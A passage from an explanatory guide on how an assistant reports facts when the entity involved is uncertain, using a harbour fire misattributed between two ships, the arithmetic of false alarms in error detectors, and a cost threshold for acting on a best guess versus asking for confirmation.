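Suppose the recordings contain two calls. At 06:39 the *Halden* asked for a pilot and gave its registration number. At 06:41 somebody reported an engine-room fire, but static covered the ship's name. The caller did mention fuel oil. Software filed the second call under the *Halden* because that ship had called last, and the assistant then attached the request for a pilot to the *Corvina*. The six rules would produce something like this:

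> **An engine room is on fire on a ship outside the port, probably the *Corvina*, but the ship is not confirmed.** A caller reported the fire at 06:41 (recording 17). The name was unclear, but the caller mentioned fuel oil, which the *Corvina* (registration 7102) is carrying. The other possibility is the *Halden* (registration 7033, grain), which had called two minutes earlier. Radioing both ships and asking the one on fire for its registration number would confirm which it is. This report was corrected at 06:46 because an earlier version named the *Halden* as the ship on fire and the *Corvina* as the ship needing a pilot. The *Halden* needs a pilot, and it gave its registration number at 06:39 (recording 16).

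The new version states that there is a fire and marks only the ship as uncertain. It gives a reason for "probably" that the harbour master can weigh, and a quick way to confirm which ship it is. The correction is for anyone who has already sent the tug to the *Halden*. The request for a pilot has no warning because the registration number identifies the ship.

It is also several times as long as the original, and the harbour master would soon start skimming if the assistant wrote this much about every ship on an ordinary morning.

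### Too many warnings

Warnings are easy to ignore when most of them are false, which can easily happen when errors are rare. In the earlier hospital example, ten of the 20,000 facts in 1,000 summaries belonged to another patient. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the wrong facts and only 5% of the correct ones. It will flag nine wrong facts and about 1,000 correct ones, so fewer than one warning in a hundred will be real.

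If the hospital runs the same detector only on the 50 patients whose names resemble another patient's, it will still find the same nine of the ten errors, because all ten were in those patients' summaries. But it will flag only about 50 correct facts, so roughly one warning in seven will be real, which gives a doctor much more reason to read them.

Designers can change an alert's sensitivity, which is how well it distinguishes real problems from harmless events, or its threshold for raising the alarm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* explains this distinction for cockpit warnings of other aircraft. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more errors. Better information about which entities are easy to confuse can improve sensitivity and so reduce both false alarms and missed errors.

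People may also respond to how often alarms occur instead of how good they are. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton found that participants in one experiment paid attention to an automated system's alarm rate and not to its behaviour. The researchers suggest this was partly because the experiment had a simple reward structure and no explicit penalty for trusting the system, so people with more at stake might be more discerning. Still, designers can't assume that readers will notice when warnings become more accurate.

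Under the US symbol standard, operators limit clutter by showing only essential additions around a symbol. Similarly, a report can keep the source, the identifier and the date of the last check behind a link for ordinary facts. It can move them into the text when another entity is also a plausible match and knowing which one is correct would change what the reader does.

### When to warn, ask or withhold

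Whether an assistant should act on its best guess depends on how costly a mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that it has the right entity, and suppose a wrong action is *k* times as bad as asking a question. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*k*, while asking costs 1. The assistant should therefore ask when

*p* < 1 − 1/*k*

If a mistake is only twice as bad as asking the user a question, as when an assistant opens the wrong document, the assistant can go ahead with any match it is more than 50% sure of and mention the other candidate. If a mistake is 20 times as bad, the assistant needs to be 95% sure. Deleting the wrong customer's records might be 1,000 times as bad, which requires 99.9%.

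A model's stated confidence isn't accurate enough for the highest of these thresholds. In tests by Poelitz and colleagues, even the better of two confidence measures differed from actual accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average. When a mistake would be very serious, the assistant should ask for confirmation or require a matching identifier, however confident the model appears.

When nobody can answer in time, or the evidence doesn't favour either candidate, the assistant should withhold the name but still report the fact. "A ship outside the port is on fire" is true and useful, and adding a guessed name would make it less reliable. Farrell's system can similarly report a broader category, such as "fighter", when the evidence doesn't support a specific type.

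Waiting for an answer can also cause harm, which the formula leaves out. If the harbour master held back the fire tug until he knew the ship's name, the fire would have longer to spread. Both ships are outside the port, so the tug can leave at once while he radios them.
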